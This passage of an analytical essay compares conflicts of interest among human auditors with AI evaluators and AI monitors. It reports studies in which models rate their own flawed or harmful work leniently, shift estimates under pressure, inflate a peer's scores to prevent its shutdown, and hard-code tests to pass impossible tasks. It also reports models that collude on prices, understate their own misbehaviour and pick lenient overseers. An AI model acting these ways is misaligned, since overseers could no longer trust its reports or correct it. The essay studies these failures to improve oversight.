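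In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 audits of testing stations, some of them undercover. After these audits and complaints from consumers, it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. More competition was still associated with more lenient testing. The checks may have kept leniency from getting worse, but a fixed price and the risk of losing a licence did not remove the advantage of pleasing customers.

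Testers elsewhere have also reported suspiciously many results just inside the limit. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the distribution of emissions results dropped sharply at the legal threshold. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### Bond ratings and factory audits

The history of bond ratings better isolates the effect of who pays. A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

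Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's, but afterwards the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the change.

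Jiang and colleagues found increases only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This fits a conflict of interest better than the other possible explanation, that companies told S&P more once they were paying it, which could have justified higher ratings. But companies with more to gain from a good rating may also have more to explain to the agency, and the comparison, unlike the backchecks in Gujarat, includes no independent measurement of whether the ratings were accurate.

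In global supply chains, either the factory or the brand buying its goods pays for the factory's audits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) compared the two arrangements in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, using nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also recorded fewer when they had visited the factory before and when they had less experience or training.

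Auditors may record fewer violations because the factories are better. A supplier that is confident of passing may be more willing to pay for its audit, and one that has been audited before may have fixed its faults. Auditors also miss some violations through honest error, as the result on training indicates. Even so, the findings on payment and familiarity agree with much other research. Short and Toffel review studies of financial, regulatory and supply-chain auditors in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, and conclude that monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the firm, can sell it other services, or face more competition.

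The harm from client payment seems to depend heavily on what else is wrong with the market, and none of these markets shows that every client-paid auditor lies. S&P's ratings rose only slightly, and the effect of one more garage was smaller still. The auditors in Gujarat were far worse, probably because hardly anybody read their reports and the going price didn't cover the work.

### Leaning towards a client without noticing

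An auditor who invents a pollution reading knows it is false, but much auditing involves judgement, which a client can influence without anyone lying. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied this problem in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010).

Participants in the experiment estimated the value of a company from the same information, some as auditors for the buyer and some as auditors for the seller. Their estimates favoured their client. They also gave private estimates, for which they were paid to be accurate, and these were biased in the same direction. Deliberate exaggeration should have disappeared when participants were paid for accuracy, so they apparently believed their biased figures.

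Professional auditors might resist this pull better, but they also have real clients and careers to consider, which the participants did not.

Penalties work poorly against a bias that the auditor does not notice. In the experiment, paying for accuracy in effect penalised bias, but did not remove it. A heavier penalty might make auditors more careful, but that helps only if they can tell in which direction they are going wrong. A regulator would also struggle to prove that a lenient judgement was wrong, since another honest auditor might have reached it.

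Disclosing who pays the auditor is easy, but it can make matters worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the other person had been fairly warned. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Similarly, a reader who learns that a developer paid for a report cannot tell from the disclosure how much the payment affected the conclusions.

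Changing who pays the auditor can change the direction of the bias rather than remove it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which people rating companies for an investor leaned towards results that suited the investor's position. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. Similarly, an AI evaluator funded by an insurer, a rival company or a donor worried about AI might lean towards finding what that funder hoped or feared.

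Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment partly as a test of an older claim by Bazerman and others that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors reported much more truthfully when their incentives changed, so their earlier reports had not reflected a fixed habit of mind. But the reform also weakened the auditors' ties to the plants, and pollution readings come from instruments, which leave little room for wishful interpretation. The experiment is good evidence that changing incentives can reduce deliberate falsification, but much weaker evidence about leniency that auditors sincerely believe is justified.

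### Can reputation keep a paid auditor honest?

Defenders of client payment reply that an auditor sells credibility. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of rating agencies, sets out the argument that an agency depends so much on investors' confidence that no single fee is worth risking it. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model in which reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments. It argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably does more to distort them than client payment does.

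S&P's record is difficult to reconcile with this argument. S&P had a reputation to protect and only a few serious competitors, yet its ratings rose when issuers began to pay, and they rose where the conflict of interest was greatest. The argument can still explain why the increase was so small. An agency that cared only about fees could have raised its ratings well above Moody's, but S&P raised its ratings only to Moody's level.

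New York's inspection garages also give some support to the idea that reputation discourages leniency. Stations open for a year or less responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones. Most new stations went out of business within two years, so they had little reputation to lose and needed to win customers quickly. But established stations also passed more cars when they had more competitors, which suggests that reputation alone was not enough to prevent leniency.

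In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, perhaps because some plants wanted to know how much they really polluted. There were too few such plants to make honest reporting the norm, since an auditor could also attract business with a reputation for leniency.

Whether reputation keeps an auditor honest depends on whose good opinion the auditor needs. A bond investor loses money if the rating is wrong, and so has a reason to avoid an agency that misleads. A car owner or a textile plant needs a document to satisfy the law and usually prefers the auditor most likely to provide it. When the law requires a report and accepts any certified auditor's signature, the people who choose the auditor may care very little about accuracy. I therefore expect reputation to encourage honesty more among AI evaluators whose readers ask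 for their reports voluntarily than among those who help a developer meet a legal requirement.

Readers also have to learn eventually who was right. Investors can compare bond ratings with later defaults. But a model that an evaluator wrongly cleared may never encounter the conditions in which it would do harm, or may do harm that nobody traces back to it, so the evaluator could keep an excellent reputation for years.

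### From chimneys to AI models

Random assignment was simple in Gujarat because 42 audit firms were available in the first year and 34 in the second, all qualified to take the same measurements. AI has few evaluators, and some specialise, as SecureBio does in biosecurity. If only one or two can test for a particular danger, assigning them at random changes little, and a developer can guess which evaluator it will get.

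An AI evaluator also needs time to understand a developer's internal systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator might assign an auditor for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. A longer assignment would save work but give the auditor and the client more time to become friendly. Short and colleagues found fewer recorded violations on repeat visits. The regulator could set a fixed term that the developer cannot extend, so the evaluator would at least expect no reward for being agreeable.

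The lack of a standard instrument for AI evaluation is a bigger obstacle. The auditors and colleges in Gujarat used the same technology and procedures, so a large and systematic difference between their readings was hard to explain innocently. Two honest AI evaluators can get different results because they phrase their tests differently or because the developer changes the model between evaluations. A bonus for matching the backcheck, like the one in Gujarat, might then reward evaluators for using the backchecker's methods or guessing its results. If both used the same weak test, their results would match but be wrong.

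Even with good instruments, a single disagreement between two readings is weak evidence of false reporting, because pollution varies from day to day. Duflo and colleagues could demonstrate false reporting because they had 566 pairs of readings from the old-system plants alone. An evaluator that examines five models a year would take a very long time to produce a comparable number of overall verdicts, so a body overseeing AI evaluators would probably have to compare hundreds of individual test results instead.

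A second evaluator could check some of what the first reports without settling how dangerous the model is. It could run the same tests on a saved copy of the model, with the same settings, and see whether the results roughly agree. It could also ask for the transcripts to confirm that the tests took place. Such checks would have caught many of Gujarat's auditors, who seem not to have taken the readings, but they would miss tests that were too easy and lenient interpretations of a worrying transcript.

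Accurate reports also help only if somebody acts on them. In Gujarat, they reduced pollution mainly at plants that polluted so heavily that their owners feared the regulator would shut them down. Under the voluntary White House accord, an evaluator could truthfully report a serious danger to the developer's board, and the developer could still release the model.

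## Do AI models used as monitors report honestly?

An AI model has no fee to earn, client to keep or licence to lose, so the reforms that worked in Gujarat would have little effect on a model auditor. Developers already use models to review code and to judge whether an agent's next action is safe. In 2026 several researchers tested whether these verdicts depend on anything besides the evidence, and found that they often did.

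### What counts as a false report from a model

Like any other monitor, a model reports falsely when its verdict contradicts the evidence it received or omits an important part of that evidence. Researchers can test for this by keeping the evidence the same and changing something that should not matter, such as who appears to have written the code. If the verdict changes, something other than the evidence influenced it. Duflo and colleagues similarly compared the same audit firms under two sets of rules, but a model is easier to study because it can judge the same case hundreds of times.

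A model can give a lenient score without intending to. It produces a rating by continuing a text, and anything in that text can affect the result, including the order of the messages. Training on human preferences also tends to reward agreement with the user, so a monitor can lean towards the welcome answer much as a well-meaning human auditor does. A model might also raise a score because it reasoned that a low one would get another model shut down. The two scores would look identical, but the remedies differ, since rearranging the prompt may fix only the unintended leniency.

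### Models that rate their own work

AI models that write code often review it too, which is convenient because they have already processed the material. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the review, using ten Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5.

They asked the model to rate the same kind of work in three formats. In the neutral format, the work was part of the user's message in a new conversation. In the second, it was in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the work and rated it in a single reply.

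One task used real bug reports from open-source software, where automated tests show whether a fix works. Given one working fix and one failing fix picked at random, GPT-5 rated the working one higher about 99% of the time in the neutral format. This fell to 92% when the fixes appeared in its own earlier reply, and to 89% when it wrote and rated them together. The drop occurred mainly because GPT-5 rated its failing fixes higher, while its ratings of working ones changed less.

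The effect on security was larger. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in software that encouraged models to write insecure code, and kept only the cases in which a model did so. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such code when the code appeared to be its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when asked in a new conversation, but 0 when asked after it had leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction, with a higher risk rating after the model's own action, were five to ten times less common.

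Telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. The bias depended on where the work appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the work. Letting a model reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

The usual way of testing a monitor understates the problem because the monitor doesn't rate its own work. A developer normally collects a fixed set of examples written by people or other models, has the monitor rate them and compares the ratings with known answers. Khullar and colleagues imitated such a test by having Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's fixes in the two formats that had misled GPT-5, and accuracy stayed at 99%. A developer who saw that result would think the formats harmless and might use them on the monitor's own work, where accuracy is closer to 90%. Any cut-off score chosen in the test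 would then let through more bad code than the developer expected.

That comparison changes both the rater and the authorship, but the same pattern held across many pairs of models, and the bias was largest when a model rated its own output. Static tests still detected some bias in computer-use scenarios, even for actions the model had not generated.

The tasks were short and simple, so the size of the bias in work lasting hours or days is unknown. Developers can easily address the bias by pasting the work into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. The finding therefore counts against the convenient practice of asking in the same conversation, and much less against using models as monitors in general. Some researchers fear that copies of a model might one day collude by going easy on one another, and scores like these could be mistaken for proof of collusion.

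### Pressure on a model auditor

A fresh conversation does not help if someone then argues with the verdict. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) studied this in financial auditing, where human auditors tend to lean towards a client. Wang had models play a senior associate, a fairly junior role, on a team auditing a fictional manufacturer. He tested twelve combinations of model and reasoning level, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family.

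The model first estimated how much the company should set aside for unpaid bills, unsaleable stock or warranty claims. In one case, management had recorded $850,000 for unpaid bills, while the audit team expected $1.9m to $2m. A second message then reported that someone considered the estimate too high or too low. It gave no argument and stated that there was no new information. The objector was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer. An objection that the estimate was too high always favoured the client, because management had recorded less than the team expected. The 9,050 challenges included control messages that only asked the model to confirm or revise its figure.

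The table gives the share of trials in which the estimate changed, for seven of the twelve settings.

| Model | Control message | Partner says "too high" | Partner says "too low" | Client says "too high" | Client says "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 17% | 94% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8% | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
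| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25% | 94% | 100% | 42% | 33% |
| Gemma 4, reasoning off | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning on | 44% | 92% | 100% | 33% | 19% |

Most models kept their estimates when the client objected. Qwen's results are hard to interpret because it changed its estimate more often after the control message than after the client's objection.

The partner had far more influence. Sonnet never gave way to the client, but when the partner called its estimate too high, it lowered the estimate in three quarters of trials. The average change across all of these trials was a fifth of the gap between management's figure and the team's, or about $220,000 in the case of the unpaid bills. A client could therefore get a lower estimate from Sonnet by persuading the partner. The GPT-6 models and Opus were safer because they almost always changed their estimates only towards the more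 cautious figure.

Colleagues of equal rank changed at least some estimates in 11 of the 12 settings, and so did the reviewer from another firm. Wang had reasoned that a model given a role at one firm would resist all outsiders, but the outside reviewer did not have significantly less influence than the colleague in any setting. He concludes that influence depended on whether the objector had a stake in the outcome. If he is right, a developer who wanted a better verdict from an evaluator's model would have the best chance of getting it if the request came from someone who appeared neutral.

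The models had some ability to hold or change a view for good reasons. When management supported its explanation with documents, the models' first estimates moved towards management's figure, by between 20 and 70 points of the gap in most settings. But unsupported opinions from certain people also moved the estimates.

When a model revised its estimate after an objection, it usually worked out the new figure again from the case materials, and it mentioned the objector in only a minority of cases. The final file would then contain a reasoned estimate but no sign of the pressure that produced it, so a reader might never learn something they would want to know. Wang recommends keeping the whole exchange.

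Wang also tested hints of a job or promotion. In some messages, the client's finance chief added that the company would be recruiting next year and had been impressed with the associate's work. In others, the partner mentioned a coming promotion. Compared with an irrelevant remark of the same length, these hints reduced movement towards the objector's position by 5.8 points of the gap. They also made the models 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to a superior and 59 points more likely to describe the hint as a threat to their independence. Opus described the client's hint as a threat every time, but never the partner's.

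The hints also contained praise, which alone may have made some models stick to their estimates. A job offer from a client is close to a textbook conflict of interest, so the models may have recognised it and might respond differently to a less obvious favour. Unlike a real client, the one in the experiment never argued its case or pressed twice. The experiment shows which objections lead a model to change its estimates, but not whether the estimates get worse, since there are no correct answers to compare them with, or whether people would do better, since it had no human participants.

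### Scoring another model

A model that assesses another model may also be influenced by the consequences of its score. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers told models about their past dealings with another model and gave them a task that could lead to its shutdown. All eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected it in various ways without being asked. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflating scores among the methods models use to keep a peer running. An assessor that does this issues a false clean report for a reason unrelated to the quality of the work.

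Yang also gave shutdown decisions to four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3), and in one condition they evaluated a peer. He sorts their behaviour into strategic override, refusal on principle and full compliance. The difference between the first two matters for honesty, because a monitor that openly refuses to help shut down another model disobeys its principal without misleading it, whereas one that raises the other model's score gives the principal a false idea of that model.

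The scenarios are artificial, which limits what they can show about ordinary monitoring. A typical monitor receives a record of some work and a question about it, with no history of cooperation and no mention of a shutdown. However, a company that runs many agents side by side may end up with monitors that have worked with the agents they check. A model that reads about a threatened colleague may also be completing a familiar kind of story. Models often recognise that they are being tested, and Golchin and Wetter (2026) note in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* that this may be partly because test data is contrived.

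The experiments are better evidence that monitors can give such scores than of how often they do. A developer can still take an easy precaution by writing monitor instructions that don't identify the assessed model or mention the consequences of a low score.

### Why more monitors of the same kind add little

Monitors can also fail together even when each one reports exactly what it found. Suppose a model overlooks ten faults in every hundred. A monitor that also overlooks 10% of faults, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, should miss only one of those ten. Now suppose the monitor comes from the same family as the model, and nine of the ten faults are of a kind that the whole family overlooks. The monitor will miss those nine and probably catch the tenth. Adding more monitors from the same family won't catch the other nine.

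Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) reason this way in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrowing the argument from engineers who study why backup systems fail together. Models of one family share training data and safety filters, so a hidden instruction that hijacks one is likely to fool another. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the nine-in-ten share for a monitor of the same family and did not measure it.

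The overlap can also be expressed as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two monitors' misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same faults. If each misses a share *p* of faults, then

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With *p* at 10%, both miss 1% of faults when ρ is 0, about 5% when ρ is 0.44, and 10% when ρ is 1. In the last case, the second monitor adds nothing. For a larger group, the number of independent opinions that *n* monitors are worth is

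n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander take a correlation of 0.44 from an earlier study of nine language models used as judges, which together were equivalent to roughly two independent judges. At that correlation, a hundred monitors would be equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. The nine models came from seven families, so buying models from several companies may not add much independence either. But they were judging pieces of text, and the correlation between monitors in safety audits could be higher or lower.

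The claim that extra monitors are nearly useless also assumes there are faults that every monitor in the family is certain to miss, which a correlation alone does not show. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit a critic, Toeda, with pointing out that the same correlation could arise because some faults are merely harder to catch than others. At a correlation of 0.44, nine monitors would all miss 4.6% of faults if they share a blind spot, but only 0.9% if the faults differ in difficulty. Tests on pairs of monitors cannot distinguish these cases, so it would take tests on groups of three or more.

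Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, how many technical components it shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence unnoticed. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by a regulator's auditor would get 0 if it relied on the developer's own model and on the audited system's account of itself, however strong the auditor's legal powers.

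They illustrate this with a calculation about faults that the audited system has missed. An outside firm that uses the developer's own family of models would find and report about 9% of them in the worst case. An internal team with an unrelated model would find and report about 52%, even though the calculation assumes that internal teams report only 60% of what they find and outside firms 90%. It also assumes that both keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. These percentages follow from the chosen assumptions, not from real audits. Copying Gujarat's change to who pays the auditor would remove a motive to hide faults, but it would not help auditors find faults that their tools cannot detect.

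A principal may count agreement among five monitors as five confirmations, when their shared blind spots make it closer to one. None of the monitors has been dishonest, but their combined report misleads unless it discloses what they have in common. A check that doesn't use a language model, such as a program that compares invoices with deliveries, avoids those blind spots, though it finds only what its programmer thought to look for.

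### Models that know someone is watching

Models can also change their behaviour because of a monitor. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave Anthropic's models programming tasks that no correct program could pass, because one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so any pass meant the model had cheated. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, always by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120.

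Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions on 60 of these tasks:

| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full record and look for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work afterwards | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases to pass tests | 1 |

Sonnet's success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, at 28 or 29 out of 30. The sentence that worked best mentioned no observer, so the others may also have worked by reminding the model what counts as cheating. If Sonnet had been calculating its chance of exposure, as an auditor does in the honesty condition, stating a rule alone should have had less effect than mentioning a reviewer.

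Monitoring sometimes made people less honest about matters that nobody checked, and Ghosh tested whether Sonnet would respond similarly. He told it that the session was recorded but gave it an extra tool that he falsely described as private and unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on four of 60 tasks, compared with six without the extra tool and 24 without the recording notice, and it never used the private tool to write the cheat. The test was large enough to rule out a full return to the cheating rate without the notice, but it could easily have missed an increase half that large.

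Sonnet and Opus did not mention the special case during the task in any of their 52 cheats. But when Ghosh took the simple step of asking for a final report, including anything the user should know, the models disclosed it in all 55 cheats he examined, three of which were Haiku's.

The study also gives some reason to worry less about monitors from the same family as the model they check. Ghosh used Sonnet as the judge, in a separate conversation, and it caught all 55 cheats and flagged only five of 202 honest passes. But these cheats were plain to anyone who read the code, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's argument about shared blind spots concerns faults that the first model did not notice. Ghosh tested the warnings on only one model and one kind of puzzle. He also developed the logging software used in the study, which gives him an interest in the subject, though he reports that the judge caught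 twice as many cheats as his automatic checks of the record did.

Warnings had much less effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The researchers scored profits from 0, for full competition, to 1, for a perfect monopoly. When told to maximise profit, the models averaged 0.44. Telling them that someone would monitor their behaviour reduced this to 0.28, but telling them that someone would monitor their thoughts left it at 0.44. The margins of error were wide enough that the drop to 0.28 could be due to chance.

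When the instructions hinted at collusion, telling the models that someone would read their reasoning led them to collude significantly more. The model that judged this reasoning rated it hardly any more collusive.

The same paper shows a weakness in monitors that read only a model's reasoning. The researchers altered the pricing model's internal activity to make it compete or collude, which moved the profit score from 0.01 to 0.78. A model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and none of the seven models tested as judges tracked the change. Such a monitor could truthfully report that the reasoning looked innocent while customers paid far more than they should. The pricing model was small and much weaker than the best current systems, so the results may not apply to those systems. They are still a good reason to show a monitor the prices as well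 as the reasoning.

### Letting a model choose its overseer

Golchin and Wetter gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6 a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour, and tested them on 150 problems designed to elicit it. Some problems contained a planted hint that could sway the answer, and others contained personal details, such as the user's age, that could bias a recommendation. A model could use the tool to alert either an AI monitor or a human one, and had to state how serious its misbehaviour was. GPT-5 read everything and decided which cases deserved a report.

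When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% as many cases as GPT-5 thought they should. Requiring at least one call to the reporting tools raised this to 87%. Making the model's evaluation depend on such a call raised it to 147%, so the models were reporting some cases that GPT-5 thought did not need it. GPT-5 rated the seriousness of 478 reported cases as medium or high, but the models had labelled 474 of these as low. These figures show that models sometimes reported serious misbehaviour but never labelled it as highly serious, which is a narrower claim than Golchin and Wetter's conclusion that models never report it.

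These models disclosed much less than the ones Ghosh questioned. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also differed in what they asked for. Ghosh requested a final report after the work was over, whereas Golchin and Wetter left each model to decide during the task whether it had misbehaved and whether to tell someone. A model that does not recognise its answer as misbehaviour has no reason to report it, so low reporting may reflect poor recognition as well as reluctance.

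The choice of monitor was more consistent. When reporting was compulsory or rewarded, most models chose the AI monitor over the human, often giving efficiency as the reason. Golchin and Wetter then gave the models a choice of an AI monitor and three human ones, described as junior, senior and lead. The tool descriptions were otherwise identical and did not mention efficiency. The models mostly chose the AI or the junior reviewer, rarely the senior one and almost never the lead.

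Golchin and Wetter infer that the models look for the most lenient overseer. Their results are consistent with this, but nothing in the experiment made one monitor more lenient than another, so the inference depends on a guess about what the monitors' labels suggested to the models. The models rated nearly all their problems as minor, so they may instead have matched the monitor's rank to the seriousness of the problem, as an employee might take a minor problem to a junior colleague before the head of the department. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by describing two monitors of equal rank, one of whom marks more strictly.

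Whichever explanation is right, the models described serious cases as minor, so those cases went to the reviewers with the least authority. A developer can prevent this by assigning the overseer and having someone other than the models judge how serious each case is.

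## What money, jobs and business link AI evaluators to developers?

Human evaluators have incomes and careers to protect, unlike the models they sometimes use as monitors. Some work for firms that developers pay, some depend on donors who own shares in a developer, and some have worked for a developer and may want to do so again. In the honesty condition, these ties can increase V, the value of future work, or B, the side benefits an evaluator could lose by reporting bad news.

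Critics documented many such ties in the autumn of 2026, but by early December nobody seems to have shown that any tie had changed what an evaluator reported.

### Fees and other business with the developer

Apollo Research, one of the evaluators that examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally asks developers for a market-rate fee because it thinks evaluators deserve fair pay. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses work if the payment depends on the result, takes no other grants or investment from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation.

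These rules exclude the crudest deals, but a developer can still put pressure on an evaluator without tying its fee to a good result, because it can hire someone else next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder whether clients will stop hiring it. A paid evaluator could lose its next contract with the developer it criticised, and perhaps work from other developers that want leniency.

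Accenture's business with Anthropic goes beyond a fee for evaluation. The two companies set up a joint business group in December 2025, nine months before Anthropic announced that Accenture's Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic described the group as an expansion of an existing partnership. According to ExecutiveBiz, the group aims to move customers from AI trials to full-scale use and to develop products for regulated industries, including the public sector.

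If Faculty found Claude unsafe, those customers might hesitate to buy. Suppose, using invented figures, that Accenture made a yearly profit of $2m from the evaluation and $50m from the joint business. A report that put off one customer in 20 would then cost Accenture $2.5m, more than it would lose if Anthropic cancelled the evaluation. New York's garages were in a similar position, since they could earn far more from a customer's future repairs than from the emissions test.

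In the long term, Anthropic favours pooled or government funding, which would stop fees from putting pressure on evaluators but leave their joint business with developers in place. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The signatories would face less competition under such a rule, but the problem they describe is real.

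Faculty's staff may never meet the consultants who sell Claude and may report exactly what they find, but there is little evidence yet to judge their reporting by. Anthropic said in October that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

### Donors who own part of a developer

METR takes no fees. It told CNBC that OpenAI did not pay it for its report on the Hugging Face attack, and Tom's Guide reports that it tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. Its funding comes mainly from donations, which have grown quickly. In August 2026 METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71m over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6m in 2024.

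METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It was once less strict about employee donations. In an older post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from AI company employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

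The ban on donations from employees does not cover a developer's outside investors. On 14 September, two days after Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) claimed on X that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success. Bass wrote that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares worth more than $7bn into the Good Ventures Foundation, and that the foundation funds most of the organisations around METR.

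Part of this is well supported. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and it later estimated the holding at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965bn, that would be worth up to $7.7bn. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

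The link from those shares to METR is much weaker. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, which advises the couple on their donations, appears on METR's list of supporters, though the list is incomplete. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Protos did not check Bass's account. Bass's statement that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" goes well beyond this evidence.

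Other links between METR's donors and Anthropic are easier to establish. METR names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. Jaan Tallinn, the main source of the money the fund distributes, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. These investments do not show how much of Anthropic either man still owned in 2026.

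METR would probably lose little if a donor's shares fell in value. If a damaging report reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, a foundation with $7bn in Anthropic shares would lose $350m. If the foundation gave away 5% of its assets each year and METR received 1% of that, METR's income would fall by $175,000 a year, which is tiny compared with $71m.

A donor who disliked a report could do far more damage by cancelling a grant. Having many donors protects METR against this, but its public list gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much it relies on any one of them. Epoch AI, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), does publish amounts. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7m in October 2026 alone. Epoch has a clearer link to the Moskovitz fortune than METR, and would lose more if Coefficient Giving withdrew.

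### Donors who expect danger

Donors may also push an evaluator towards alarming findings. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and it warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems. Many of its donors presumably give because they share that worry. If METR reported year after year that the danger was small, some might give their money elsewhere. An evaluator might also lean towards a worried donor's view without noticing, as people rating companies for an investor did.

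Bass also accuses METR's donors of paying for alarming journalism about AI through the Tarbell Center. His two accusations seem to conflict, since an evaluator that protected Anthropic would play down the danger of its models. Bass answers that alarm helps Anthropic by making its models seem powerful and by building support for regulation that Anthropic could shape.

He offers no evidence that this motive influenced a METR report, but he is right that alarming findings can be good for business. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A result that frightens readers worried about safety might also encourage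 investors to buy.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. This is evidence against a strong bias towards alarm at METR, but it doesn't rule out a slight one, because nobody has independently measured how dangerous those models were.

### A rival's stake in an evaluator

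In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Menlo Ventures, which led that round, is also a major investor in Anthropic.

This tie could make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might win customers if Goodfire published a report that damaged OpenAI, and Goodfire may want Anthropic to invest again in its next funding round. Goodfire also has a reason to be lenient, because OpenAI could end its access. Outsiders can't tell which motive is stronger and have no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

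The announcements do not specify whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman does not claim that it does, and he leaves open whether Anthropic still holds its stake. The investment was public, so OpenAI presumably knew about it and chose Goodfire anyway. The arrangement was only weeks old in early December, and nobody has shown that the investment affected Goodfire's work.

Individual evaluators may also own shares in the company they evaluate, so a bad report would reduce their wealth. Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, has written that she sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work.

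### Past and future jobs

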